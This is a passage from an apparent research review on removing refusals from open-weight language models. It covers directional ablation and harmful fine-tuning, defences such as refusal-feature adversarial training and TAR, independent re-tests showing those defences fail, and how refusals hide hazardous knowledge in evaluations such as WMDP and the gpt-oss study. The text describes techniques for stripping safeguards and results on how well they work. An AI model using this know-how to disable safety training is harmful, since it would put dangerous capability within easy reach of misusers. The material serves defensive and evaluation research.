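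Training a model to give longer refusals is another way to spread the refusal signal. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025), Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on refusals that give a neutral overview of the topic, decline the request, and then give ethical reasons. After ablation, the ordinary versions refused 14–21% of harmful requests, while the retrained versions refused 91–97%.

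These are large differences, but the judge only sorted answers into safe and unsafe, so an ablated model that gave only the harmless overview would presumably have counted as refusing. Ablation also damaged two of the retrained models more than their ordinary versions. The retrained Llama-2 7B's MMLU score fell from 46.4 to 41.8, while the ordinary version's fell from 47.5 to 46.8. Abu Shairah and colleagues take this as a sign that refusal had become more entangled with the model's other abilities. However, the larger of their two Qwen models still refused after ablation, with almost no such loss.

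They also suggest that the retrained models keep refusing because ablation leaves harmful and harmless prompts further apart in activation space than it does in ordinary models. Their measurements support this only in part. Ablation reduced the distance by a smaller proportion in the retrained models. But in Llama-2, the two groups of prompts ended up closer together in the retrained model (61 units) than in the ordinary one (83 units), even though the retrained model refused far more often. Distances in different models may not be comparable, and something other than distance evidently affects refusal.

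### Training under ablation

A more direct defence is to ablate the refusal direction while training the model to refuse. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, minimise

−p × log P(r | x, ablated) − (1 − p) × log P(r | x) − log P(a | u)

Here x is a harmful request, r is a refusal, u is a harmless request, and a is a helpful answer to u. The probability of ablating the direction on a given harmful example is p. When the direction is ablated, the model has to find another basis for refusing. Because the direction moves as the weights change, the researchers recomputed it regularly during training.

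The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model answered harmfully after ablation. The middle column is a control in which the model received the same training data without ablation.

| Model | Original | Ordinary refusal training | Training under ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 53.3% | 50.8% | 10.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 85.6% | 70.0% | 21.1% |
| Gemma-7B | 92.8% | 44.2% | 18.8% |

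The control shows that most of the improvement in Llama and Mistral came from the ablation, not from extra refusal training. In Gemma, ordinary refusal training alone produced more than half of the improvement. MMLU scores changed by less than one point in all three models. When ablated, the retrained Llama model often still opened in a friendly, willing tone and then declined, so its refusals no longer depended on the first few words of the response.

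Yu and colleagues note that some attacks still worked when they moved the model into a language or style unlike the prompts used to compute the direction. Even if refusal survives ablation, its signal may not have spread. Young cites a study of a 7-billion-parameter model in which adversarial safety training moved refusal to an earlier layer, where it still occupied only a few dimensions.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) combines random ablation of the refusal direction during training with training answers that begin harmfully, much like those in the recovery training that Qi, Panda and colleagues tried. According to Young's review, the method cut the success rate of attacks by about 95%. Ablating too rarely gives the model too little practice at refusing without the direction, while ablating too often makes it start refusing harmless requests.

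### Training against later fine-tuning

Resisting ablation is no guarantee against fine-tuning. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, therefore simulate fine-tuning while they train the safeguard. Their method, TAR, starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard, makes a copy, fine-tunes the copy as an attacker might, and measures how far the safeguard has failed. It then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. If θ stands for the weights, the training minimises

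λ₁ × average of L(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × K(θ)

L is low when the safeguard survives the simulated attack, and K is low when the model keeps its general abilities. The two λ's set the balance between these aims.

One version of the method is meant to suppress hazardous knowledge, and another to preserve refusals. With the first version, Llama-3-8B scored 28.1% on the biology part of WMDP, where guessing gives 25%. Its score averaged 35.2% after 26 kinds of fine-tuning attack, while the unprotected model scored 70.5%. With earlier methods of suppressing knowledge, the score had returned to between 61% and 66% after attacks. The protection also lowered accuracy on unrelated MMLU subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%.

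The version of TAR meant to preserve refusals helped much less. After fine-tuning, an average of 63.9% of harmful requests succeeded, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary safety-trained model. Its score in a conversation test also fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. TAR's good results therefore come mainly from suppressing knowledge, which is a different safeguard from refusal and is easier to confuse with real ignorance.

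### Safety data during pretraining

Developers can also teach refusal during pretraining. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* describes 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 600 billion tokens. The researchers rewrote harmful passages to keep the useful facts while explaining the dangers, and turned the worst material into dialogues in which someone asks for help and the model declines. Some models also saw a marker that flagged harmful text. The models began training on this material at the start of pretraining, after 20% or 60% of it, or never. Before that point, they trained only on safe text.

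With ordinary text generation, models that started safety training after 20% or 60% of pretraining were the safest at the end of pretraining, and those that read only safe text were the least safe. After further training on school mathematics, models that had started from the beginning or after 20% did best. Starting from the beginning also worked best when the researchers used the marker to discard likely harmful continuations as the model wrote. Earlier starts did not reduce scores on general ability.

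This is some evidence that refusals need not be superficial, but training on school mathematics is a mild test compared with deliberate removal. Young cites one study in which a 1.7-billion-parameter model with the full set of pretraining measures resisted ablation better than versions with fewer of them. Nobody has shown that this holds for models large enough to raise serious concern about hazards.

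### What happened when others repeated the tests

The defences against fine-tuning have done badly in independent tests. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-examined TAR and an earlier method, RepNoise, which pushes a model's internal representations of harmful text towards random noise. They tested the models released by each method's developers and used only the kinds of attack that the developers had said their method could withstand.

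Other researchers repeated three of the original attacks on TAR five times each. In the worst run of each attack, the protected model's score on the biology part of WMDP rose from about 25% to more than 60%, close to the unprotected model's score. The original results fell within the range of the five runs, so TAR's developers had reported them correctly but had not seen how much they varied. RepNoise's developers had reported that their model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. In the worst of the repeated runs, its answers were almost as harmful as those of a model with no defence.

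The score also recovered when Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the TAR model on material that the method was never meant to suppress, so the knowledge must have remained in the weights, as in the earlier unlearning experiments. The researchers also recovered knowledge from an earlier version of the TAR model without any fine-tuning. It scored about 25% on the standard form of WMDP but more than 45% when they changed the format of the questions and read its full answers.

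They also found side effects that the original tests had missed. The latest TAR model scored 4.8% on GSM8K's mathematics problems, compared with 74.4% for the unprotected model. The TAR model often gave nonsensical answers to elementary biology questions. On one set of harmful requests, its rate of harmful answers rose from 4.3% to 18.8%, so a safeguard against one kind of hazard had weakened the model's general refusals.

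Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested whether defences against fine-tuning hold up against methods that involve no fine-tuning. They tested two defences, TAR and SEAM. SEAM is designed so that harmful fine-tuning ruins the model's general abilities. They report that the share of harmful answers rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the model and the test set. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with SEAM, it rose from 0–2% to 73–96%, which is barely better than with no defence. TAR held up better, with a rise from 5% to 26% on one test set and from 4% to 62% on another. On a third, they give two inconsistent figures for TAR, 33% and 77%.

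They counted a request as answered if any of up to 96 edited versions of the model answered it. This suits a worst-case assessment but overstates how often any single edited model would answer. When they added ablation to the training of both defences, the attacks' success fell by 10–20%, so the protection was far from complete. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete standard, because people who run a model themselves can often alter its prompts or activations more easily than its weights.

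### Whether raising the cost is enough

People who build these defences do not usually promise complete protection. Tamirisa and colleagues assume an attacker with limited computing power, since anyone with a large share of the computing power needed for pretraining could train an unprotected model instead. On this view, a safeguard succeeds if it makes misuse expensive enough to deter most people, and even an imperfect first method shows that progress is possible. Qi and colleagues accept that the defences they tested may still make misuse more expensive in some cases. They also see value in safeguards that only prevent accidents, such as a customer weakening a model's refusals by fine-tuning it on harmless data.

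The force of this reply depends on how much the cost rises. A forum post, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, splits it into two factors:

cost of removal = cost per training step × number of steps needed

The post estimates that the 10,000 steps of fine-tuning in *Deep Ignorance*, one of the longest tests of any defence, cost about $200 for a small model. Each step costs more for a larger model, but the post's author knew of no rigorous study of how the number of steps needed changes with model size.

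Refusals also have to be removed from an open-weight model only once, because whoever does it can publish the result. Young notes that many such models are already available for download. Making removal hard enough to deter thousands of people does little if one of them is still willing to do it. The case for making removal harder is stronger for a company's own fine-tuning service, where each customer has to start again and the company can watch for attempts.

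Better defences may also make hazard tests harder to interpret. Young describes a defence that lets attackers remove the refusals but makes the model give false answers to most hazardous questions. An evaluator could easily mistake those answers for a lack of knowledge.

### What a fair durability test would include

Qi and colleagues compare a good durability claim to a safe's rating. A TL-15 rating, for example, means that a safe can withstand an expert with a specified set of common tools for 15 minutes. The developer of a safeguard should likewise state which changes to the model the safeguard is meant to withstand and how much effort they assume an attacker will make.

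Within those limits, testers should design attacks specifically for the defence, because an attack that fails against it may need only a small change to work. They should repeat each attack and report the worst result as well as the average. TAR's developers averaged over many attacks that were mostly variations on the same approach, so the few that worked best hardly affected the result, even though someone trying to misuse the model would choose one of those.

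A test of hidden knowledge should use more than one question format and include fine-tuning on unrelated material to distinguish suppressed knowledge from missing knowledge. It should also cover a wide range of ordinary tasks, since a model that produces nonsense will pass almost any safety test. Young's results for Gemma are a reason to report each source of harmful prompts separately.

Most studies test a model only before and after an attack. *TamperTest*, a framework for comparing open-weight models, instead measures safety and ability throughout fine-tuning and combines them into a single number. The timing matters because a model may lose its refusals early in fine-tuning and its usefulness only later. In that case, an attacker would stop while the model was still useful, but a test at the end would measure a model too damaged to be dangerous.

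## How much knowledge a refusing model's score can hide

Removing a model's refusals can raise its score on one hazard test from zero to well above that of human experts, yet leave its scores on other tests almost unchanged. Much of the difference comes from the test format, because models can refuse questions that require a written answer but almost never refuse multiple-choice ones. Evaluators therefore have to work out which scores refusals affect before estimating how much knowledge those refusals hide.

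### The same questions with and without options

WMDP, the test behind several of the results so far, has 3,668 questions by experts: 1,273 on biology, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on cybersecurity. They are mostly harmless in themselves and stand in for knowledge that would be too dangerous to publish. Each question has four options, so guessing earns about 25%. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest at random, its accuracy is

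A = k + (1 − k)/4

which gives k = (4A − 1)/3. An accuracy of 57% then means that the model knows about 43% of the answers, and an accuracy of 85% means that it knows 80%. This is only a rough correction, because a model can often rule out an option or two without knowing the answer.

In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues gave the WMDP questions to two models with about 8 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. In the multiple-choice version, they told the models to reply with only a letter. In the open version, they removed the options and rewrote the 830 questions whose wording depended on them. Because a model may refuse a question on one attempt and answer it on the next, they asked the Llama model each open question ten times and the Qwen model eight times.

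The Llama model refused in about 10% of its open responses and the Qwen model in just over 1%. Safety-trained models usually refuse openly harmful requests far more often, but lower rates are expected here because the test uses stand-ins for such requests.

The researchers then sorted the Llama model's questions into those it never refused, those it refused up to five times in ten, and those it refused more often. In the multiple-choice version, the model almost always picked a letter, even for questions it usually refused in the open version, and its accuracy was about the same in all three groups. In several subject areas, it did at least as well on the questions it usually refused as on those it never refused. The number of refusals had no statistically significant correlation with whether the model picked the right letter.

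The model was evidently about as likely to refuse questions it could answer as questions it could not. If it had refused mainly when it was unsure, its accuracy would have been lower on the questions it refused. But Epifantsev and colleagues did not grade the open answers, so their result shows only that the model could recognise the right answer among four.

### How a letter displaces a refusal

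To find out where the two versions diverge inside the model, they used a tuned lens, a tool that estimates which token a model would produce if it stopped at a given layer. The estimate at layer l is

pₗ = softmax(W × norm(Aₗhₗ + bₗ))

Here hₗ is the residual stream, and Aₗ and bₗ translate it into the form the last layer would produce. Researchers train a separate translation for each layer. The norm function rescales the result, W turns it into a score for every token, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities.

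In the multiple-choice version, the probability of the correct letter rose steeply between layers 15 and 18 of the Llama model and between layers 22 and 25 of the Qwen model, whether or not the model refused the open version. The probability of a refusal stayed near zero throughout. In the open version, the probability of the token that usually opens a refusal grew gradually from about layer 11 in the Llama model, and it grew more for questions the model usually refused.

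They also measured the cosine similarity between the activations and the refusal direction. At layer 11 of the Llama model, questions that the model usually refused scored about 0.11 to 0.12 in their open version and about 0.035 in their multiple-choice version, which is close to the score of about 0.03 for harmless prompts. Openly harmful prompts scored about 0.34. Part of the difference between the two versions may arise because a multiple-choice prompt ends in different words from an open one.

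Ablating the refusal direction barely changed the probabilities of the answer letters, so the direction does not seem to encode the answer. A letter-only score should therefore be about the same before and after ablation.

Epifantsev and colleagues also tested whether choosing a letter actively suppresses refusal. They ranked the Llama model's attention heads by how strongly each favoured the four answer letters and switched off the top ten. On questions that the model usually refused in open-ended form but answered correctly in multiple choice, the probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.65, and the probability of a refusal rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Switching off random heads in the same layers had little effect.

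This is good evidence that the two responses compete, but the heads explain only a small part of the effect. When the model was not forced to give a letter, the probability that it refused such questions was about 0.5, ten times as high. The heads are also in layers 24 to 31, well after the layers where the correct letter becomes likely.

The results for Qwen3-8B were weaker. It refused so few questions that the comparison of activations used groups of 40 and 27, and the cosine similarities were close to zero in both versions. Switching off its answer-letter heads did not bring refusals back. The evidence for what happens inside the model therefore comes mainly from one Llama model, although both models almost never refused when they had to give a letter.

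### Which scores refusals lower

Refusals become rare when the model is told to reply with only a letter, not merely when it is shown the options. Epifantsev and colleagues varied the instructions given with 154 questions that the Llama model usually refused in the open version but got right in multiple choice. When the model was told that it faced a multiple-choice question with one correct option, the probability of a refusal was still between 0.34 and 0.52. Telling it to reply with only a letter cut this to about 0.05 and raised the probability of the correct letter to about 0.75. The instruction had a similar effect on Qwen3-8B. An evaluator who shows a model the options but lets it reply freely may therefore still get many refusals.

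Open questions can also be harder for reasons unrelated to refusal. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared multiple-choice and open formats in five models, using 220 matched items from several tests. On MMLU, the general-knowledge exam, accuracy was 9.2 percentage points higher with options than without. On a test of factual recall, it was only one point higher, which was not statistically significant. A model graded the open answers, so some of the MMLU difference may come from the grading. Even so, an evaluator should not attribute the whole difference between a multiple-choice score and an open one to refusals.

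Refusals have almost no effect on a letter-only WMDP score. They lower the score on an open-ended test in proportion to how often the model refuses, which depends largely on how harmful the questions appear. This explains how OpenAI's o1 could refuse most hazardous chemistry questions and still do well on the chemistry part of WMDP. A high WMDP score shows that a model has relevant knowledge, but it doesn't show whether the model would share it.

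### Accuracy times compliance

Dombrowski and colleagues combine the two kinds of test in their Safety Gap Toolkit, a set of programs for comparing open-weight models with and without their safeguards. They want to measure a model's effective dangerous capability, meaning its ability to give accurate, usable instructions in response to harmful requests. The direct way would be to ask realistic dangerous questions and check the replies against expert answers. They knew of no such test, and publishing one could itself be dangerous. Instead, they measure knowledge and willingness on separate sets of questions and multiply the results:

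E = A × C

A is the model's accuracy on WMDP. C is its compliance rate on a set of openly harmful questions, 283 of them on biology, 312 on chemistry and 516 on cybersecurity, which they published without answers. The safety gap is

G = A′C′ − AC

where A′ and C′ are the values after removing the safeguards. The product has the same form as the score on a test that counts refusals as errors, except that accuracy and compliance now come from different questions.

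To keep refusals out of A, the toolkit compares the probabilities the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D as the first token of its reply and records the most likely letter, so the model never has to state an answer. Suppose a model gives a 90% probability to a word that opens a refusal, 6% to B and less to each of the other letters. It would almost certainly refuse if it generated a reply, but the toolkit records B.

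Consider a model with a WMDP accuracy of 0.85 that complies with 5% of harmful requests as released and 95% after its safeguards are gone:

With safeguards: 0.85 × 0.05 ≈ 0.04

Without safeguards: 0.85 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81

The model's knowledge is the same in both cases, but its effective dangerous capability is 19 times as high in the second. The safety gap is about 0.77.

### Results by size of model

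Dombrowski and colleagues applied the toolkit to Meta's 2024 Llama 3 models. They removed refusals by ablation and, separately, by fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples. The table gives their biology results as shares between 0 and 1. The last three columns are products of the rounded rates.

| Model | WMDP accuracy | Compliance as released | Compliance, ablated | Compliance, fine-tuned | Product as released | Product, ablated | Product, fine-tuned |
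|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.83 | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.32 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 0.85 | 0.03 | – | 0.80 | 0.03 | – | 0.68 |

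Neither intervention changed any model's accuracy by more than 0.01. This supports the scoring method, because if refusals had been distorting the choice of letter, removing them would have changed the accuracy. It also suggests that refusal training left the knowledge that WMDP measures intact.

The researchers could not ablate the 405-billion-parameter model because it was too large for the toolkit to modify on their hardware. They fine-tuned a compressed version of it with separate software, so its figures are not strictly comparable with the rest. If ablation had raised its compliance to between 0.98 and 1.00, as it did in the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models, the product would have been between 0.83 and 0.85.

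The paper concludes that the safety gap widens as models grow, with Llama-3.3-70B as an exception because it complied with 18% of the harmful biology questions even before the intervention. In the full results, however, Llama-3.1-70B complied with 39%. These exceptions interrupt the trend. With ablation, the gap was 0.73 for the 8-billion-parameter model but only 0.66 for Llama-3.3-70B, which had fewer refusals to remove. With fine-tuning, the gap also dipped at 70 billion parameters before reaching its highest value, 0.65, in the largest model. The capability that remains after removing refusals increases with model size more consistently than the gap does.

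Part of that growth came from more complete removal of refusals. From the 1-billion- to the 8-billion-parameter model, the product after ablation nearly doubled, from 0.38 to 0.73. Accuracy rose by about a third and compliance after ablation by almost half, so better removal of refusals contributed more than additional knowledge. Compliance was already close to complete at 8 billion parameters, so nearly all of the increase from 8 to 70 billion came from knowledge.

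The method of removal matters for the same reason. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the product was 0.73 with ablation and 0.53 with fine-tuning, although accuracy was almost the same. The fine-tuning figure was lower mostly because fine-tuning left some refusals in place, so an evaluator who had tried only that method would have underestimated the model.

Scores for the released versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models can be misleading. WMDP accuracy in biology rose from 0.51 in the smallest model to 0.84 in the largest, but compliance with harmful biology questions fell from 0.74 to 0.21. The product of accuracy and compliance therefore fell from 0.38 to 0.18, which would make the smallest model look more dangerous than the largest. The toolkit found no usable refusal direction in the smallest model, but in the others the product after ablation increased with size, from 0.60 for the 1.5-billion-parameter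 model to 0.82 for the largest.

The formula overstates capability because it counts lucky guesses as knowledge. A model that knew nothing but answered every harmful question would have an effective dangerous capability of 0.25. Correcting the smallest Qwen model's accuracy for guessing reduces its effective dangerous capability from 0.38 to about 0.26.

### Whether accuracy carries over to refused questions

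Multiplying accuracy by compliance assumes that a model is as likely to be right about the questions it refuses as about those it answers. If it mostly refused what it knew, the product would be too high for the released version, and if it mostly refused what it did not know, the product would be too low. The possible error has limits. If both rates described the same questions, the share that the model both answered and got right would have to lie between

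A + C − 1 (or zero, if that is negative)

and the smaller of A and C. For an accuracy of 0.85 and a compliance rate of 0.95, the range is 0.80 to 0.85. For a compliance rate of 0.05, it is 0 to 0.05. The assumption therefore hardly matters when a model answers nearly everything or nearly nothing. It matters more for a model such as Llama-3.1-70B as released, where the range is 0.22 to 0.39. The finding that accuracy on WMDP was about the same for refused and answered questions suggests that the product is a reasonable estimate even there.

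A more serious problem is that the two rates come from different questions. WMDP consists of harmless questions with four options, while the compliance test uses harmful questions that require a written answer. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is too high if models are worse at answering dangerous questions than the harmless ones used as proxies. That seems quite possible, since a dangerous task may require a long chain of correct steps, and someone attempting it would have no options to choose from. The compliance test cannot show whether this is true because it has no answers to grade against.

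The product is therefore best used to compare versions of the same model. A rise from 0.04 to 0.81 shows that refusals had hidden nearly all of whatever the model could do. It does not mean the model would correctly answer 81% of dangerous questions.

### A score of zero on a test of written answers

An evaluator has to remove a model's refusals and grade its answers to learn how much it knows about the questions it refuses. Wallace and colleagues did this for gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight reasoning models that OpenAI released in August 2025. One of their four biology tests, Gryphon Free Response, requires long written answers about biological threats. The released model scored 0.0 because it refused. Human experts score about 20%, so someone who treated the zero as a measure of knowledge would have concluded that the model knew far less than the experts.

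Wallace and colleagues then trained the model further with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. This brought refusals close to 0% and preserved the model's score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Its score on Gryphon Free Response rose to 62.5%, about three times the expert level.

Unlike in the 2023 fine-tuning experiments, the score measured whether the answers were correct as well as whether the model was willing to give them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that specialists helped write detailed marking guides for the questions. OpenAI then had an earlier model, in a version from before it added safety measures, mark the answers using these guides. The marks still came from an automatic grader, but OpenAI checked its marking against a biosecurity expert's.

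The model is unlikely to have gained the knowledge from the extra training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own answers and receives only a score for each, so it picks up few facts. If it had learned much biology this way, its scores on the other biology tests should have risen too.

### Separating refusals from new knowledge

Wallace and colleagues then tested the model after adding web browsing, and again after adding training on biology. The table gives the scores in per cent, and each column includes the changes to its left.

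| Biology test | Released model | Refusals removed | Browsing added | Biology training added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response (written answers) | 0.0 | 62.5 | 66.9 | 71.5 |
| Tacit Knowledge (multiple choice) | 68.0 | 67.0 | 75.4 | 75.7 |
| ProtocolQA (short answers) | 26.5 | 22.5 | 25.6 | 28.2 |
| TroubleshootingBench (short answers) | 23.0 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 25.7 |

On Gryphon Free Response, removing refusals accounted for 62.5 of the final 71.5 points, or 87%. Browsing added 4.4 points and biology training another 4.6. This split depends on the order of the steps, because a model that refused every question would have scored zero however much biology it learned. If OpenAI had removed the refusals last, all 71.5 points would have seemed to come from that step. The best estimate of the knowledge hidden by refusals is 62.5%, since browsing and biology training may have added new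 information.

The released model rarely refused questions on the other three tests, which ask about practical laboratory knowledge and faults in experimental procedures but have no openly harmful purpose. Removing refusals barely changed the scores on two of them and lowered the score on the third, ProtocolQA, by four points. That is about four questions out of 108, which could easily be chance. Browsing provided nearly all of the improvement on Tacit Knowledge.

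Two of these three tests require written answers, so a written format does not by itself lead to many refusals. OpenAI reports a similar pattern in its closed models, which in earlier tests also answered the harmless stand-in tasks but refused Gryphon. Refusals depend on format and content together, and they lower a score most when a question is openly hazardous and the model has to answer it in its own words.

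These results also bear on whether accuracy on harmless questions carries over to dangerous ones. Without refusals or browsing, the same model scored 67.0% on Tacit Knowledge, 62.5% on Gryphon Free Response and only 22.5% on ProtocolQA, so no single test would have predicted its scores on all the others. Relying on a stand-in can also make a model look less dangerous than it is. This model scored well below the median expert's 42% on ProtocolQA but far above the expert level on the questions that the released model refused, so someone who judged its knowledge by ProtocolQA alone would have underestimated how well it could answer those questions. These comparisons are rough because the tests measure different skills and use different marking schemes.

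In OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, gpt-oss also scored 0% without hints when it had to carry out a complete attack on a simulated computer network. Unlike the zero in biology, which hid considerable knowledge, this score reflected what the model could do with the methods OpenAI tried. The model never refused the company's cybersecurity tests, so there were no refusals to remove, and extra training in the field did not raise the score. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the failures to poor general skills in long tasks, such as managing time and using tools.

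METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed a draft of OpenAI's study before its release. It asked the company to report refusal rates before and after the fine-tuning, and to distinguish failures caused by refusals from those caused by lack of ability. OpenAI responded with results for the version that had received only anti-refusal training, which make it possible to separate the effects of refusal from those of browsing and biology.

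Removing refusals also made it possible to check another safeguard, the reduction of biology texts in pretraining data. OpenAI had cut several sets of these texts by about half for gpt-oss but not for its closed model o4-mini. When Wallace and colleagues gave both the same anti-refusal training, the models performed similarly on biology, so the reduction seems to have had little effect. Comparing the released versions on Gryphon Free Response could not have measured this effect, because both would have refused to answer. O'Brien and colleagues found a large effect when they removed the relevant texts almost entirely from the training data of much smaller models.

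### The comparison with o3 and the decision to release

For the final assessment, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" level. In biology, a "High" model could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. They used a version of o3 without refusals because the released version's score on Gryphon Free Response would have been misleadingly low. After all the added training, gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on Tacit Knowledge and lower on the other three tests. The largest difference was on ProtocolQA, where o3 scored about 39% and gpt-oss about 28%.

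ProtocolQA was particularly important because, according to METR, it was the only one of the four biology tests OpenAI used at the time on which o3 had not exceeded the expert level. A model that did better on it might have crossed the threshold. METR therefore asked for extra checks on ProtocolQA and for training closer to the test's subject. OpenAI added that training, but gpt-oss still fell short of both o3 and the experts.

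The company also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models that were already available, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. After the researchers used special prompts to get past these models' refusals, all three scored within the margin of error of the fully trained gpt-oss on Gryphon Free Response. On most of the biology tests, at least one of them came close to gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues did not give these models the same extra training, so they probably underestimated what the models could do, which makes gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was.

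OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High level in biology or cybersecurity even after the fine-tuning, and the company released the weights. Wallace and colleagues judged the added risk small, but warned that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could eventually make dangerous capabilities widely available.

Outsiders cannot fully check the judgement about the threshold. When METR asked for clear criteria for the High level, OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it did not disclose them. METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement that let OpenAI review METR's account before publication. METR assessed the study's method rather than the decision to release the model.

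The worst case could also be higher than these results show. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* treats ordinary tests of a model's answers as a lower bound on what a modified version could do. Fine-tuning raises that bound but does not set an upper limit. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used fairly little training data and simple tools, and that further pretraining on the texts OpenAI had filtered out might have added more knowledge.

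OpenAI later relied on the same estimate for gpt-oss-safeguard, two content-classification models it fine-tuned from the gpt-oss models. The *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* argues that the worst-case results carry over because the additional training included no new biology or cybersecurity data. The argument is reasonable for hazardous knowledge, since training without hazardous material should add little of it. Anyone looking for a stronger starting point could also still use the original gpt-oss weights.

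## What removing refusals cannot recover, and what it damages

A model that has stopped refusing may still answer badly. If it never had the ability, its low score is accurate. But if removing refusals damaged the model or left some refusals in place, the score understates what the model could do. Evaluators have to tell these cases apart, and a refusal rate does not help them.

### The same task for models of three sizes

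In *Willing but Unable*, Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) used a programming task to separate willingness from ability. They asked models to rewrite safe code so that it contained a particular, well-known security flaw. Such code is useful for training software to detect these flaws. They tested three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder, each before and after directional ablation. Every version attempted 20 longer programs and 50 short ones, three times each. An attempt counted as a success if at least one of three automatic checkers flagged the flaw and two of the researchers then confirmed it.

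| Model | Refused, longer programs | Succeeded, longer programs | Refused, short programs | Succeeded, short programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, original | 0.0% | 31.7% | 6.7% | 50.0% |
| 3B, ablated | 1.7% | 25.0% | 0.0% | 48.0% |
| 7B, original | 73.3% | 21.7% | 4.7% | 94.0% |
| 7B, ablated | 0.0% | 90.0% | 0.0% | 89.3% |
| 14B, original | 100.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| 14B, ablated | 0.0% | 88.3% | 0.0% | 96.7% |

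A refusal rate measures only a model's willingness to comply. Before ablation, refusal rates alone would make the 14B model look the safest and the 3B model the most dangerous. After ablation, every model complied almost fully, so the remaining differences in success reflect ability. The 14B model succeeded in 88–97% of attempts, the 7B model in 89–90% and the 3B model in only 25–48%.

Damage from ablation probably doesn't explain the 3B model's poor results. The original version, which rarely refused, did about equally badly, allowing for variation between runs. When the model failed, it often copied the safe code and added a comment, or changed the wrong part of the program. A refusal test would count both responses as compliance.

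The original 14B model wrote no code in any of its attempts. After ablation, at least 95% of its attempts contained valid code. An evaluator who relied only on an automatic check for valid code could have concluded that the original model could not program.

The 7B model was apparently about as accurate on requests it used to refuse as on the others. Before ablation, it answered in 16 of 60 attempts at the longer programs and succeeded in 13 of those, or 81%. After ablation, it answered in all 60 and succeeded in 90%. The 16 earlier answers are too few for a precise comparison.

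The study covered one model family, one security flaw and 70 programs. The task was also too easy to show reliable differences between the larger models, since the 14B model beat the 7B model by about seven points on the short programs but did no better on the longer ones. Nobody read the answers that all three checkers passed, so the true success rates may be somewhat higher.

### Damage that multiple-choice tests miss

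Removing refusals barely changed WMDP accuracy in the models that Dombrowski and colleagues tested. They also asked the models 100 harmless trivia questions without answer choices and had another model rate the answers. The fine-tuned models typically scored 10 to 30 percentage points below the originals, with smaller losses in larger models, while the ablated models scored about the same as the originals. Fine-tuning on harmless examples did similar damage, so the harmful content of the training data was probably not the cause.

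Multiple-choice accuracy did not reveal this damage because it depends only on which of four letters the model finds most likely. A written answer consists of many tokens, and an early mistake can spoil the rest. Suppose an edit lowers a model's chance of getting each step of a problem right from 99% to 97%, and the answer is correct only if every step is:

One step: 0.99 falls to 0.97

Twenty steps: 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82 falls to 0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54

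The same damage lowers scores by two points on one-step questions and by 28 points on twenty-step questions. Real models can correct their mistakes, but this difference may help explain why mathematics scores sometimes fall much further than general knowledge scores.

*Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) measured such losses in three models. The table shows their scores on GSM8K's school mathematics problems before and after ablation. One method searched automatically for the best edit, while the other two computed a single edit directly.

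| Model | Original | Search-based method | Two direct methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 44.6% | 40.1% | 43.6% and 44.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 48.5% | 48.4% | 47.6% and 48.3% |
| Yi-1.5 9B | 70.9% | 52.1% | 72.4% and 70.5% |

The search-based edit lowered the Yi model's mathematics score by 18.8 points but its MMLU score by only 1.6. Young suggests that the parts of a model used for mathematics may overlap with those used for refusal. But the direct methods left the same model's mathematics intact, so ablation does not have to cause this damage. Those methods may have removed fewer refusals, however, since Young reports remaining refusals only for the search-based method. Each result comes from a single run, and the Yi model's apparent gain of 1.5 points is within the margin of error.

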